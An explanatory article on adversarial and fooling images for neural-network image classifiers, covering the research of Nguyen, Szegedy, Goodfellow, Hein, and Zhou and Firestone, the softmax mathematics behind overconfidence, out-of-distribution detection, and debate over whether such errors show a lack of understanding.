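# Machine misclassification and human perceptual error: what the comparison shows about AI understanding

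## Networks that see objects in noise, and what this is said to show

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all classifiers are now neural networks. They sort photographs and read handwritten digits, and on some standard tests they do as well as people. They also make mistakes that people do not seem to make. Researchers can construct images that look like nothing in particular to a person but that a classifier labels as a familiar object with almost complete confidence. Some people take these mistakes as proof that the networks do not understand what the objects are. Others answer that human vision also makes mistakes, and that falling for an optical illusion does not show that a person fails to understand what they are looking at.

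One widely reproduced example is a square of coloured static that a classifier labelled "robin" with more than 99% confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made it with a program that altered random pixels over many rounds and kept whatever raised the classifier's score. To a person it looks like an untuned television. Very close inspection may reveal a small clump of pixels near the middle, as Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, but there is no beak or wing. The network's performance on ordinary photographs, many of them of birds, was close to the best of its time. The puzzle is how it could do so well on photographs and still label a picture with no bird in it "robin" with such high confidence, and whether this error should change how we interpret its success on the photographs.

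### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The robin static was 256 pixels wide and 256 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers in all. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the classifier as a function f from m pixel values to one of k labels. The network computes the label from the pixels using only arithmetic. To train it, engineers repeatedly run photographs with known labels through it and adjust the constants in that arithmetic so that the right label scores higher.

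Nguyen and his co-authors used a copy of AlexNet, a 2012 network design, trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its top choice was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. Many of the categories are dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart.

The network outputs a confidence along with the label. Its last step, called softmax, divides 100% among all the labels on the list, and the confidence is the winning label's share. This measures how one label scored against the others, so it resembles a person's "I'm sure" only in name. The list also had no entry for "none of these", so the best the classifier could have done with static was to spread the 100% almost evenly, giving each label about a tenth of a per cent. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a nearly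 even spread as the desirable output for such inputs. Ordinary training does not require it, because every picture in the training set belongs to one of the categories.

### Fooling images and perturbed images

The robin static is a fooling image, a pattern in which people see no object but which a classifier labels with high confidence as a familiar one. A perturbed image is a real photograph changed slightly so that the classifier changes its label but people usually do not. Here "adversarial image" covers both kinds, as it does for Zhou and Firestone. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a guest post for a data-science site, uses "adversarial" only for perturbed photographs and puts fooling images in what he calls the "rubbish class".

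The standard example of a perturbed image is a panda. The network GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with about 60% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then added a faint pattern that looks like noise but was calculated from the network's parameters, and the label changed to "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) gives the confidence of the new label as 99.3%. The change to each pixel was so small that saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format removes it, and the two pandas look the same on the page.

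The network changes its label for the panda after an alteration nobody can see, but it also applies the label "robin" to a picture that looks nothing like a photograph of a robin. The statistician Cosma Shalizi considered both kinds of error in reading-group slides he later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He concluded that the boundary around all the images people would count as the same kind of thing looks nothing like the boundary a network draws. He also thought, at least about the perturbed photographs, that the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". Its designers asked for good performance on more pictures like the training pictures, which they got, and specified nothing for the gaps between those pictures.

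Both kinds of image are imperfect evidence about understanding. A person who still says "panda" may simply be unable to see what changed. Zhou and Firestone stress that eyes and monitors both lose detail that the network receives directly as numbers, so a person's steadiness may owe more to the limits of eyesight than to a better grasp of pandas. With static, people can see the whole pattern, but no label on the list is correct, so the classifier could respond correctly only by giving low confidence. For the altered panda, the correct label was available and the network did not choose it. Fooling images are also more robust in practice. Buckner reports that removing noise or rotating the picture undid the effect of many early perturbed images, and that nonsense patterns survived such treatment better.

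### How researchers found them

Attempts to trick classifiers are older than either picture. In a set of lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) begins the history in 2004, with work on getting junk mail past spam filters. In December 2013, Szegedy and his colleagues reported that a good image classifier would give an image a different label after a change too small to see, and they called such inputs "adversarial examples".

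"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested whether networks that do well on new photographs are also stable under tiny changes. The researchers reasonably expected them to be, since a tiny change to a photograph does not turn a dog into something else. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, where f gives the network's label for an image. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One figure shows randomly chosen photographs, all of which AlexNet labels "ostrich" after changes too slight to notice.

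Two further results made chance an unlikely explanation for this. First, random noise was much less effective at causing errors. Digits so noisy that a person could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while digits with a much smaller but calculated change never did. Second, images made to fool one network also tended to fool others, which is now called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits and altered new digits to fool one of them. When they scaled up the changes somewhat, the other network got 43% of those digits wrong, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. They wrote of "blind spots" and asked how a network could do well on new images and still fail on near-copies of them. They said they had no deep understanding of how common such images were, and they made no claim about whether networks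 understand objects.

Two more papers appeared in the same month a year later. In one of them, Nguyen and his co-authors hoped their program would produce recognisable pictures, but it produced mostly abstract patterns and static. High-scoring static was harder to produce than high-scoring patterns. After 20,000 rounds, only 45 of the 1,000 categories, including the robin, had a static image that scored 99% or more, and typical static from the same search scored far lower. Patterned images, with stripes or repeated shapes, reached high scores in most categories. Nguyen and his co-authors drew the fairly modest conclusion that the images reveal differences between human and computer vision, and put in doubt how far a network's ability extends beyond the kind of picture it trained on.

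Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had a quick method for perturbing images, and they also found that fooling inputs could be found with almost no searching. In a later post, Goodfellow mentions a network that labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples "horse" with high confidence. The three wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the true concepts behind the labels, but have built "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occuring data". The phrase refers to the painted house-fronts, with nothing behind them, that Prince Potemkin supposedly set up along Catherine the Great's route.

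Their closing section says only that good test scores do not *imply* that a model truly understands its task, a weaker claim that people who quote the village comparison tend to leave out. This removes a reason to credit the network with understanding but does not, by itself, give a reason to deny it. The stronger claim is better matched by a comparison Goodfellow (2018) makes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Hans gave right answers for the wrong reason, and people had to change the conditions to discover this. On this view, showing a network static is such a change. By 2020, Buckner writes, the discoveries had led many researchers to suspect that whatever intelligence these networks have is "alien" and "brittle".

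### The argument from error and the parity reply

None of these papers sets out the inference from bizarre mistakes to missing understanding as a formal argument. Written out, the argument from error goes like this:

1. Whoever understands what a robin is would not confidently call plain static a robin.
2. The classifier confidently calls plain static a robin.
3. So the classifier does not understand what a robin is.

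The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion depends mainly on the claim about what understanding rules out. No experiment on networks alone could establish that claim, because it covers everything that understands robins. The best evidence for it is that people, who do understand robins, do not behave this way. The claim about the classifier looks like a plain report of a result, but the words "calls" and "confidently" normally describe a speaker who means something. The experiment recorded a label with the highest share of a fixed total, and whether that amounts to calling something a robin is open to dispute.

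The argument is also limited to AlexNet, an old network, and extends to other systems only as far as they make the same mistake. Nguyen and his colleagues also evolved fooling images against GoogLeNet, and AlexNet gave about a fifth of them the same label as GoogLeNet did, so in 2015 the problem affected more than one design.

The parity reply holds that if confident error is compatible with understanding in people, it should be compatible with understanding in networks. People see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, which psychologists call pareidolia. They also see the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, even after someone has explained the effect. These errors are systematic, yet we do not conclude that the people who make them have no idea what a face or the moon is. According to the reply, anyone who denies that networks understand because they make confident errors is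 holding them to a standard that people would fail. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2017) draws a similar analogy, describing adversarial examples as "like optical illusions for machines".

At most, the reply blocks an inference. It gives no positive reason to think that AlexNet understands robins. It is also strongest against the view that any confident mistake counts against understanding, which few careful people hold. The premise above concerns only one kind of mistake, so a defender can grant that people have illusions and still say that mistaking static for a robin is not one of them.

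Goodfellow takes roughly this line in the guest post. Images made to fool one network tend to fool others, even those with a different design and different training pictures. He reasons that if human brains made the same kind of mistake, these images should also work as illusions on us, and they do not. His argument has a testable premise, and it shifts the dispute from whether people err to whether they err in the same way as networks.

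Zhou and Firestone doubt that illusions are the right comparison. People distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking there is a dog in the sky. A classifier has one list of labels and no way to mark the difference, so "robin" may be closer in meaning to "more like a robin than like anything else on the list" than to "there is a robin here". This limitation excuses the classifier's answer, since it could not have given a more careful one. But being able to tell what resembles a robin from what is one might well be part of knowing what a robin is, in which case the classifier lacks part of that knowledge.

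### Three conclusions from one picture

People draw at least three different conclusions from the robin static, and often move between them within a paragraph. They say that the network is unreliable, that it sees differently from people, and that it does not understand objects. Goodfellow and his co-authors make all three claims in the passage around the Potemkin village, where they say that the classifiers fail on unusual inputs, that distances inside the network do not match the differences people perceive, and that the networks have not learned the underlying concepts.

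Unreliability is a matter of how often a system errs and under what conditions. Nguyen and his colleagues worry that somebody could hold up a patch of noise to a security camera in place of a face. That would be a problem whatever goes on inside the system, and whether or not people make the same error. Unreliability also doesn't show whether a system understands what it classifies, since a birdwatcher without her glasses is unreliable but still knows what a robin is.

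A network sees differently from people if it gets from an image to a judgement in a different way. Such a difference matters a great deal to scientists who use networks as models of the visual system. With this use in mind, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, say that confident labels on such images suggest a fundamental difference in how people and networks classify. But a different way of classifying need not be a worse one. A colour-blind person sorts fruit by different cues from most people and understands fruit just as well. A system could also closely resemble human vision and still have no grasp of what the things it sorts are.

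The claim that a network does not understand objects is the boldest of the three and the hardest to test, partly because "understand" is a loose word. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept, but a rough definition is enough to start with. Someone who understands what a robin is can tell robins from things that share some of their features, can still do so when the view or the setting changes, and can connect "robin" with other knowledge, such as that robins are living birds and that a drawing of a robin is not a robin. A small child has some of this understanding and an ornithologist has more. It does not require consciousness, or at least the argument from error does not depend on its doing so.

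A person makes a perceptual error when they take something, because of how it looks, to be other than it is. The standard is what is actually there, so an illusion would still be an error if everyone shared it. Discussions of adversarial images often add a second standard implicitly, because, as Zhou and Firestone observe, an image counts as adversarial partly on the assumption that a person would label it differently. The network is wrong about the robin static by both standards, since there is no bird and people do not report one. The standards can give different results when a picture also fools people, or when a network detects something real that people miss. "Misclassification" is the more neutral term, since it means only that the network gave the picture a false label. For this to be a perceptual error in the full sense, the network would also have to take the static to be a robin,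 and a false label is not enough to show that it does.

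## How a classifier becomes confident about noise

The robin static is one of the highest-scoring pictures that Nguyen and colleagues' program found. The meaning of its 99% score depends on how the program searched and how classifiers score static that nobody has selected.

### Searching for high scores

The researchers ran the search against two networks, AlexNet and LeNet. LeNet is much smaller and sorts handwritten digits into ten categories. It had learned from 60,000 examples in MNIST, a standard collection, and got 0.94% of its test digits wrong.

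The program was an evolutionary algorithm. Most such algorithms pursue one goal at a time, but this one stored the best picture found so far for each label. In every round it altered a stored picture, ran the result through the network, and replaced the stored picture for any label where the new one received higher confidence. An altered version of the best "lizard" could therefore become the best "robin". The program used only the network's outputs, not the constants inside it.

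The pictures the search could find depended on how the program stored them. With direct encoding, it stored the colour values of every pixel and changed each value independently. At first each value had a 10% chance of changing, and that chance halved every 1,000 rounds. Nothing linked a pixel to its neighbours, so the pictures looked like static from start to finish.

With indirect encoding, the program stored a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The formula combines simple functions, such as a sine wave for repetition and a bell curve for mirror symmetry. A single change to the formula can alter the whole picture in a regular way. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used similar formulas to breed pictures that people could recognise. A network trained on ImageNet often gave those pictures a label related to the breeder's name for them. The program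 could therefore produce recognisable pictures, though most of its output was unrecognisable.

For every digit, the program needed no more than 50 rounds to produce static that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Patterned images reached the same confidence in only a few rounds. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, and its median confidence across categories was only 21.59% when the search ended. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in a quarter as many rounds.

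AlexNet is often unsure about real photographs too, so its confidence on them is a useful baseline for these figures. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that confidence for 50,000 photographs the network had not trained on. The median was 60.3% overall, 86.7% for photographs it labelled correctly, and 33.7% for those it got wrong. So a typical patterned image, with no object that people could see, scored slightly higher than a typical photograph that AlexNet got right. Someone who saw only the confidence scores could not have told which pictures contained an object.

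The patterned images worked poorly for one group of categories, ImageNet's roughly 130 categories of dogs and cats, where even the best images scored low. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. AlexNet had been trained on far more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other things, so it may have learned them better, which would suggest that larger training sets help. Or similar labels may have competed with each other, since a pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel tends to raise the scores for other spaniels as well. Low scores caused by this competition would reveal little about how well AlexNet had learned dogs.

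The researchers also tried gradient ascent, a more direct method. Unlike the previous method, it uses the constants inside the network. A program calculates how the score for a chosen label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, moves every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a trace of noise, this produced mostly unrecognisable pictures with an average confidence of 99.99%. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the pictures somewhat easier to recognise but lowered the average confidence a little, to 98.6%. If confidence depended on how much a picture looks like the object, it should have risen.

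Finally, the researchers tested whether the images exploited an accident of one network. They trained a second copy of AlexNet from a different random starting point and showed each copy the patterned images evolved against the other. The two copies gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected from random labelling. But when they agreed, the network that the image had evolved against was nearly always more confident, and only 6.1% of the images scored 99% or more on both. Agreement was much lower between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The search also worked against the averaged confidences of three different networks, and within 4,000 rounds it found images scoring at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. The images evidently exploit something that different networks share, but also much that is peculiar to one network.

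### Static that nobody selected

Classifiers are much less confident about ordinary static, at least when they have a long list of labels. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) ran 100 images of random noise through Inception-v4, a later and more accurate ImageNet network. The leading label was "kite", with an average confidence of 8.4%, followed by "envelope" with 3.1%, and the top five labels together got 19.6%. Confidence was far from evenly spread across the labels, but no label's average was close to certainty.

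The label a network gives to noise is predictable. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gave four ImageNet networks 1,000 noise images each. One network labelled 99.3% of them "chain mail", another labelled 93.6% "prayer rug", and a third labelled 98.9% "doormat". The fourth labelled 78.8% "window screen" and most of the rest "jean". These percentages are shares of the images and don't measure the networks' confidence. Menn and colleagues suggest that each network defaults to a category made of simple grids and squares when it finds no other features it can use.

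That guess is reasonable for doormats and window screens, but it does not fit every case. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had AlexNet and GoogLeNet sort very noisy photographs into a short list of everyday categories, and both ended up choosing "bottle" every time. The favoured category usually changed with the network or the type of distortion. It did not match how common the categories were in the training photographs, so the networks were not falling back on the most frequent label, as a system with no information might sensibly do. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, labelled nearly all random noise "bird", and that retraining it from a new starting point or changing its design made no difference. Menn and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 networks favoured "bird" and others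 favoured "cat".

Ordinary noise falls under a few labels and leaves many others empty. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ResNet152, an ImageNet network, assigned none of a million noise patterns to almost half of its categories. The patterns were much smaller than the network's training images, so the exact share may differ for full-size static. Even so, the result helps explain why the program of Nguyen and colleagues needed thousands of rounds and still failed for most categories.

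Networks with fewer labels to choose from classify noise with more confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested four small networks on slightly blurred noise. They then used a program to adjust each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel by at most 30% of its range. The table gives the average confidence of the winning label.

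| Trained on | Number of labels | Its own test pictures | Blurred noise | Noise after a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 network gave unselected noise a worryingly high score, though lower than for real pictures. The search removed that difference for all four networks. Classifiers are too confident about random noise, to a degree that varies a lot between networks. A separate fault is that a search can find noise about which they are almost completely confident. The robin static is evidence of this second fault, and it greatly exaggerates the first.

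### How scores become percentages

Softmax works from a raw score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. If there are K labels with scores f₁ to f_K, the share of label k is

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)),

where exp(f) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power f.

If three labels have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top label gets 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Multiplying every score by five gives 10, 5 and 0. The labels are in the same order, and the middle score is still halfway between the others, but the exponentials are now about 22,026, 148 and 1, and the top label gets 99.3%. Anything that stretches the scores raises the confidence, even if it has nothing to do with the object.

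Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the top label 66.5%, and so do scores of −98, −99 and −100. If the scores measured how much evidence a picture contains for each label, a picture with a lot of evidence for every label and a picture with almost none for any could get the same percentages. This is why a label can get a much higher percentage than the others on a picture that doesn't resemble any of the options.

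The formula also explains some of the differences between Nguyen's results. If all the losing labels tie, a winner among ten labels needs a lead of about 6.8 points to reach 99%. Among 1,000 labels it needs about 11.5, because the many small shares add up. That is one reason, though surely not the only one, why digits were easier to fake than photographs. Close rivals have an even larger effect. A single competitor one point behind keeps the winner below 73.1%, however low the other 998 score. A pattern that matches several breeds of spaniel equally well therefore cannot get high confidence for any of them, which supports the second explanation for why the dog classes were harder to fake.

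Hechtlinger and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of probability. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given picture x. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(x|y) is how likely such a picture is among pictures of y, p(y) is how common y is, and p(x) is how likely the picture is overall. For static, p(x|robin) and p(x) are both tiny, but dividing one by the other can give a number close to 1. The classifier then picks the least unlikely label, and its confidence doesn't reflect how unlikely the picture was under all of them. Nguyen and colleagues made the same diagnosis. Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible pictures among its labels, so the region labelled "robin" extends far beyond the small part that photographs of robins occupy. A picture deep inside that region can score highly even if it is far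 from any photograph.

### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this for ReLU networks, a large family named after an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every score is a straight-line function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where V and a are constants for that region.

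Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. There are only finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. The line must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, each label's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two labels' scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others eventually grows without limit. This has the same effect as continuing the multiplication by five from the example above, and the confidence approaches 100%.

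The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition that ordinary trained networks should meet. It does not hold for all classifiers, because confident extrapolation depends on the design. Hein and colleagues also studied an older design, the radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training examples. Far from every example, its scores fade to zero, and softmax then spreads the 100% probability almost evenly across the classes.

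The theorem does not explain the robin static, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so multiplying static by larger and larger numbers soon produces values that no image can have. The theorem concerns inputs far outside that range, a limitation that Hein and colleagues state themselves.

One experiment tested whether networks are also overconfident on valid images, whose pixel values all lie within the permitted range. It multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, which had a median of 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, and then clipped every value back to the permitted range. On all four networks, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%, so the method does produce overconfidence on valid images. But clipping at a factor of 8.1 sets nearly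 nine-tenths of the values to the maximum, which should produce an unusual kind of image, mostly white with coloured specks. For images, experiments therefore have to establish overconfidence away from the training data separately for each network.

### Adding a label for nonsense

If the classifier errs because it has to choose from a list of objects, an obvious remedy is to add "none of these" to the list. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by giving patterned images that had fooled a network a new label and training a new network on the enlarged collection. They then repeated the search to see if it could still find images that scored highly for the real objects.

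The remedy failed for digits. The first round added 6,000 fooling images to the 60,000 digits, but the search found images that fooled the new network as easily as the old one. The researchers then repeatedly added 1,000 of the latest fooling images and retrained, until they had a fifteenth network and fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Each new network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the search found new ones. The median confidence for newly evolved images varied from one network to the next, with a low of 72.5%, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

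For ImageNet, a single round of retraining made a large difference. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images under a 1,001st label, about seven times as many as in an ordinary category. The network's median confidence on new patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and it was no worse at labelling real photographs. Retraining with fewer fooling images had not worked.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the formula-made patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are just a few strokes on a plain background. One of their checks supports this. They showed the retrained network 70 pictures from Picbreeder, which people had bred to look like something, and it put 45 of them under the new label. It had learned to detect pictures made by this kind of formula, including ones in which people see an object. Detecting such pictures is a good defence against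 this particular search, but it is different from recognising that a picture contains no object.

Hein and colleagues got almost the reverse pattern with noise. They trained networks to spread their confidence evenly across the labels when shown random noise. Confidence on that kind of noise fell to 10%, the minimum with ten labels. When they then searched for noise that would score highly, the digit network's average confidence was only 10.2%, but the CIFAR-10 network's was 98.5%. So digits are not always the harder case. The outcome depends on where the search starts and how far it may go. A stronger version of the training includes the search and corrects the network on the worst noise it finds. This lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 11.2% without raising the error on ordinary pictures. But the same network's average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of object,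 stayed at 76.4%.

### Declining unfamiliar pictures

In practice, pictures of things not on the classifier's list of labels are a more common problem than evolved static. Researchers call such pictures "out-of-distribution" and have developed many methods for detecting them. Most methods compute a score from a trained classifier and reject any picture whose score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the confidence itself. Others measure how far the picture's features are from those of the training pictures, where features are the intermediate quantities the network computes before it scores the labels.

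Hechtlinger and colleagues built a classifier that estimates p(x|y) separately for each label and may return no label at all. It returned no label for any of their 100 noise images, even on a lenient setting. On a stricter setting, it also returned none for 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock, while Inception-v4 gave 7 of them labels such as "spider web" and "ant" with confidence above 50%. The new classifier took its features from an existing ImageNet network, so that network's internal quantities did distinguish noise from photographs, but an ordinary final step discards the distinction. However, on a setting where the new classifier's output included the right label for half of real photographs, it returned no label for about a quarter of all the photographs.

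Later tests have been less encouraging. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found that the standard tests were faulty. In one popular collection of supposedly unfamiliar pictures, 59.5% of a sample contained an object from the ImageNet list, so detectors were being penalised for correct answers. The researchers made a cleaner collection by inspecting 5,879 photographs one by one. The best detector still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, as bagels. Good results on difficult photographs also did not guarantee good results on plain black, white and grey images, such as a broken camera might produce. With one modern network, simple confidence rejected all of these plain images, while two of the more sophisticated feature-based methods accepted them all.

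Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that low confidence means the classifier cannot decide between labels, not that none of them applies. A photograph containing several listed objects gets low confidence even though it is familiar. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog has the feature it uses to identify trucks. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks, setting the threshold so that each accepted 95% of familiar pictures. Confidence and similar scores then let through more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. The scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, though this may be partly because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues had noticed, those pictures often show the stripes of actual zebras, which are on the ImageNet list.

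Li and colleagues also repeated the added-label test with ordinary photographs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans under "anything else", but it failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding ten years earlier that the extra label covers things that resemble its examples. Training a network to give low-confidence answers to a broad set of pictures outside its categories helped on most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on altered images of familiar objects, such as noisy ones. Larger networks trained on far more data did better, but even the largest made errors that no choice of score could remove.

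Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for a different solution, a generative model, which learns what whole pictures are like as well as how to tell the labels apart. Such a model could in principle assign a very low p(x) to an unfamiliar picture and discount the label. Generative models could not handle ImageNet in 2015 but can now, and Li and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem. In some of their tests, models that described the familiar pictures better were worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, and a modern image-generating model failed badly.

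Researchers have continued to revise the tests as well as the methods in the past year. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still tests on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that classifiers consistently mislabel with high confidence, although Bitterwolf and colleagues had found objects from the classifiers' list of labels in a fifth of the ImageNet-O pictures they checked. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) proposes a new test drawn from ImageNet's own validation photographs, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection to differences between the datasets rather than the novelty of the pictures. Classifiers can learn to decline particular kinds of strange input, including random static, but nobody in this literature has shown a general ability to decline whatever is not on the list.

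### What the patterns contained

Many of the patterned images contain something connected with their label, which people can find once they know the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Among the digit images, those labelled "1" tend to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Separate runs of the search often produced different patterns for the same label, so there was usually more than one way to get a high score.

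Many of the images repeat one element many times, which could have been only a side effect of the formulas. But when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies to see which parts of a pattern mattered, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had contributed to the score. A network that took account of overall shape should have given a lower score to an image with far more buttons than a real remote control has. The researchers suggested that these networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects.

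There is no comparable clue for the static. The network responded to something in the pixel values, but its confidence does not show what. The static may contain faint traces of patterns that occur in photographs of robins and that people do not notice. It may equally contain many unrelated patterns that each raise the score slightly and have nothing to do with birds. A search based only on the final percentage would find either kind of picture, with the same 99% score.

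## What people see in images made to fool networks

If people can tell which label a network gave a fooling image, the image must contain something visible that points to that label, which provides some evidence about what the network responds to. Nguyen and his co-authors described some of their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not test this on anyone. Zhou and Firestone tested it in eight online experiments with 1,800 people.

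### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that can identify pictures but sometimes gives surprising answers. They then showed participants pictures that had led to such answers and asked them to guess the machine's answer for each. Each experiment had 200 participants, except the last, which had 400. The researchers excluded anyone who typically answered in under a second, though the results held up with those people included.

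The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. People saw each image above two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly everyone (98%) chose it more than half the time, and it was the majority choice for 45 of the 48 images.

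Someone looking at an orange-yellow blob may prefer "bagel" to a random label such as "pinwheel" just because bagels are roughly that colour. The second experiment therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". People now agreed with AlexNet on 62% of trials, and 91% of them still preferred its first choice overall. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can see "deeper features" in the images than colour. But AlexNet's second choice may not be a very hard alternative. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, AlexNet's confidence in its first choice was generally above 99%, so its distant second choice need not be the label that people would find most tempting.

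In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone then repeated the experiment with a new group, without mentioning a machine. They asked "What is this?" and told people to pick a label if they had to. The results were almost the same. This could mean that people naturally agree with the machine. It could also mean, as the blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* notes, that the first group had ignored the instruction to think like a machine and had said what the pictures looked like to them.

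### Static, digits and photographs

For static, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task. People saw eight of Nguyen's static images side by side, including the robin, together with one label and five real photographs of the thing it named. They had to pick the static image that matched the label. They picked the one AlexNet had given that label 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People did better than chance on all eight images, and for six of them the most popular choice agreed with the network's.

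People also improved over the trials. Zhou and Firestone take this as a sign that practice helps. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* suggests instead that people ruled out images they had already used, which they could do because all eight stayed in view and each label came up once. A line fitted to the scores in that reanalysis rises from about 23% on the first trial to about 35% on the last. Ruling out images cannot explain all of this. Someone who assigns the eight images at random, using each one once, still has only a one-in-eight chance of being right on every trial, and people were already well above that at the start. They must have seen something in the images, most likely the small clumps of pixels near the middle.

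The other three experiments used perturbed images. In one, people saw handwritten digits that LeNet had classified correctly until they were altered to fool it, and guessed which wrong label it had given. They were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Even this small margin is hard to interpret, because the blog reanalysis found that people answered "8" very often regardless of LeNet's label. Another experiment used photographs with a patch of coloured noise in one corner, which led a network to label a subway train "milk can". People did well on these, but the patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the object named in the wrong label. The last experiment used computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures, such as an orange that a network labelled "power drill", and people did only moderately better than chance.

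### How one dataset gives both 90% and 10%

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which is easy to confuse with how often people agreed with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the second figure, the mean agreement, from the experiments' public data. The table gives both.

| What people saw | Choices | People above chance | Mean agreement | Guessing |
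|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned images, "guess the machine's label" | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned images, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
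| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered textures | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

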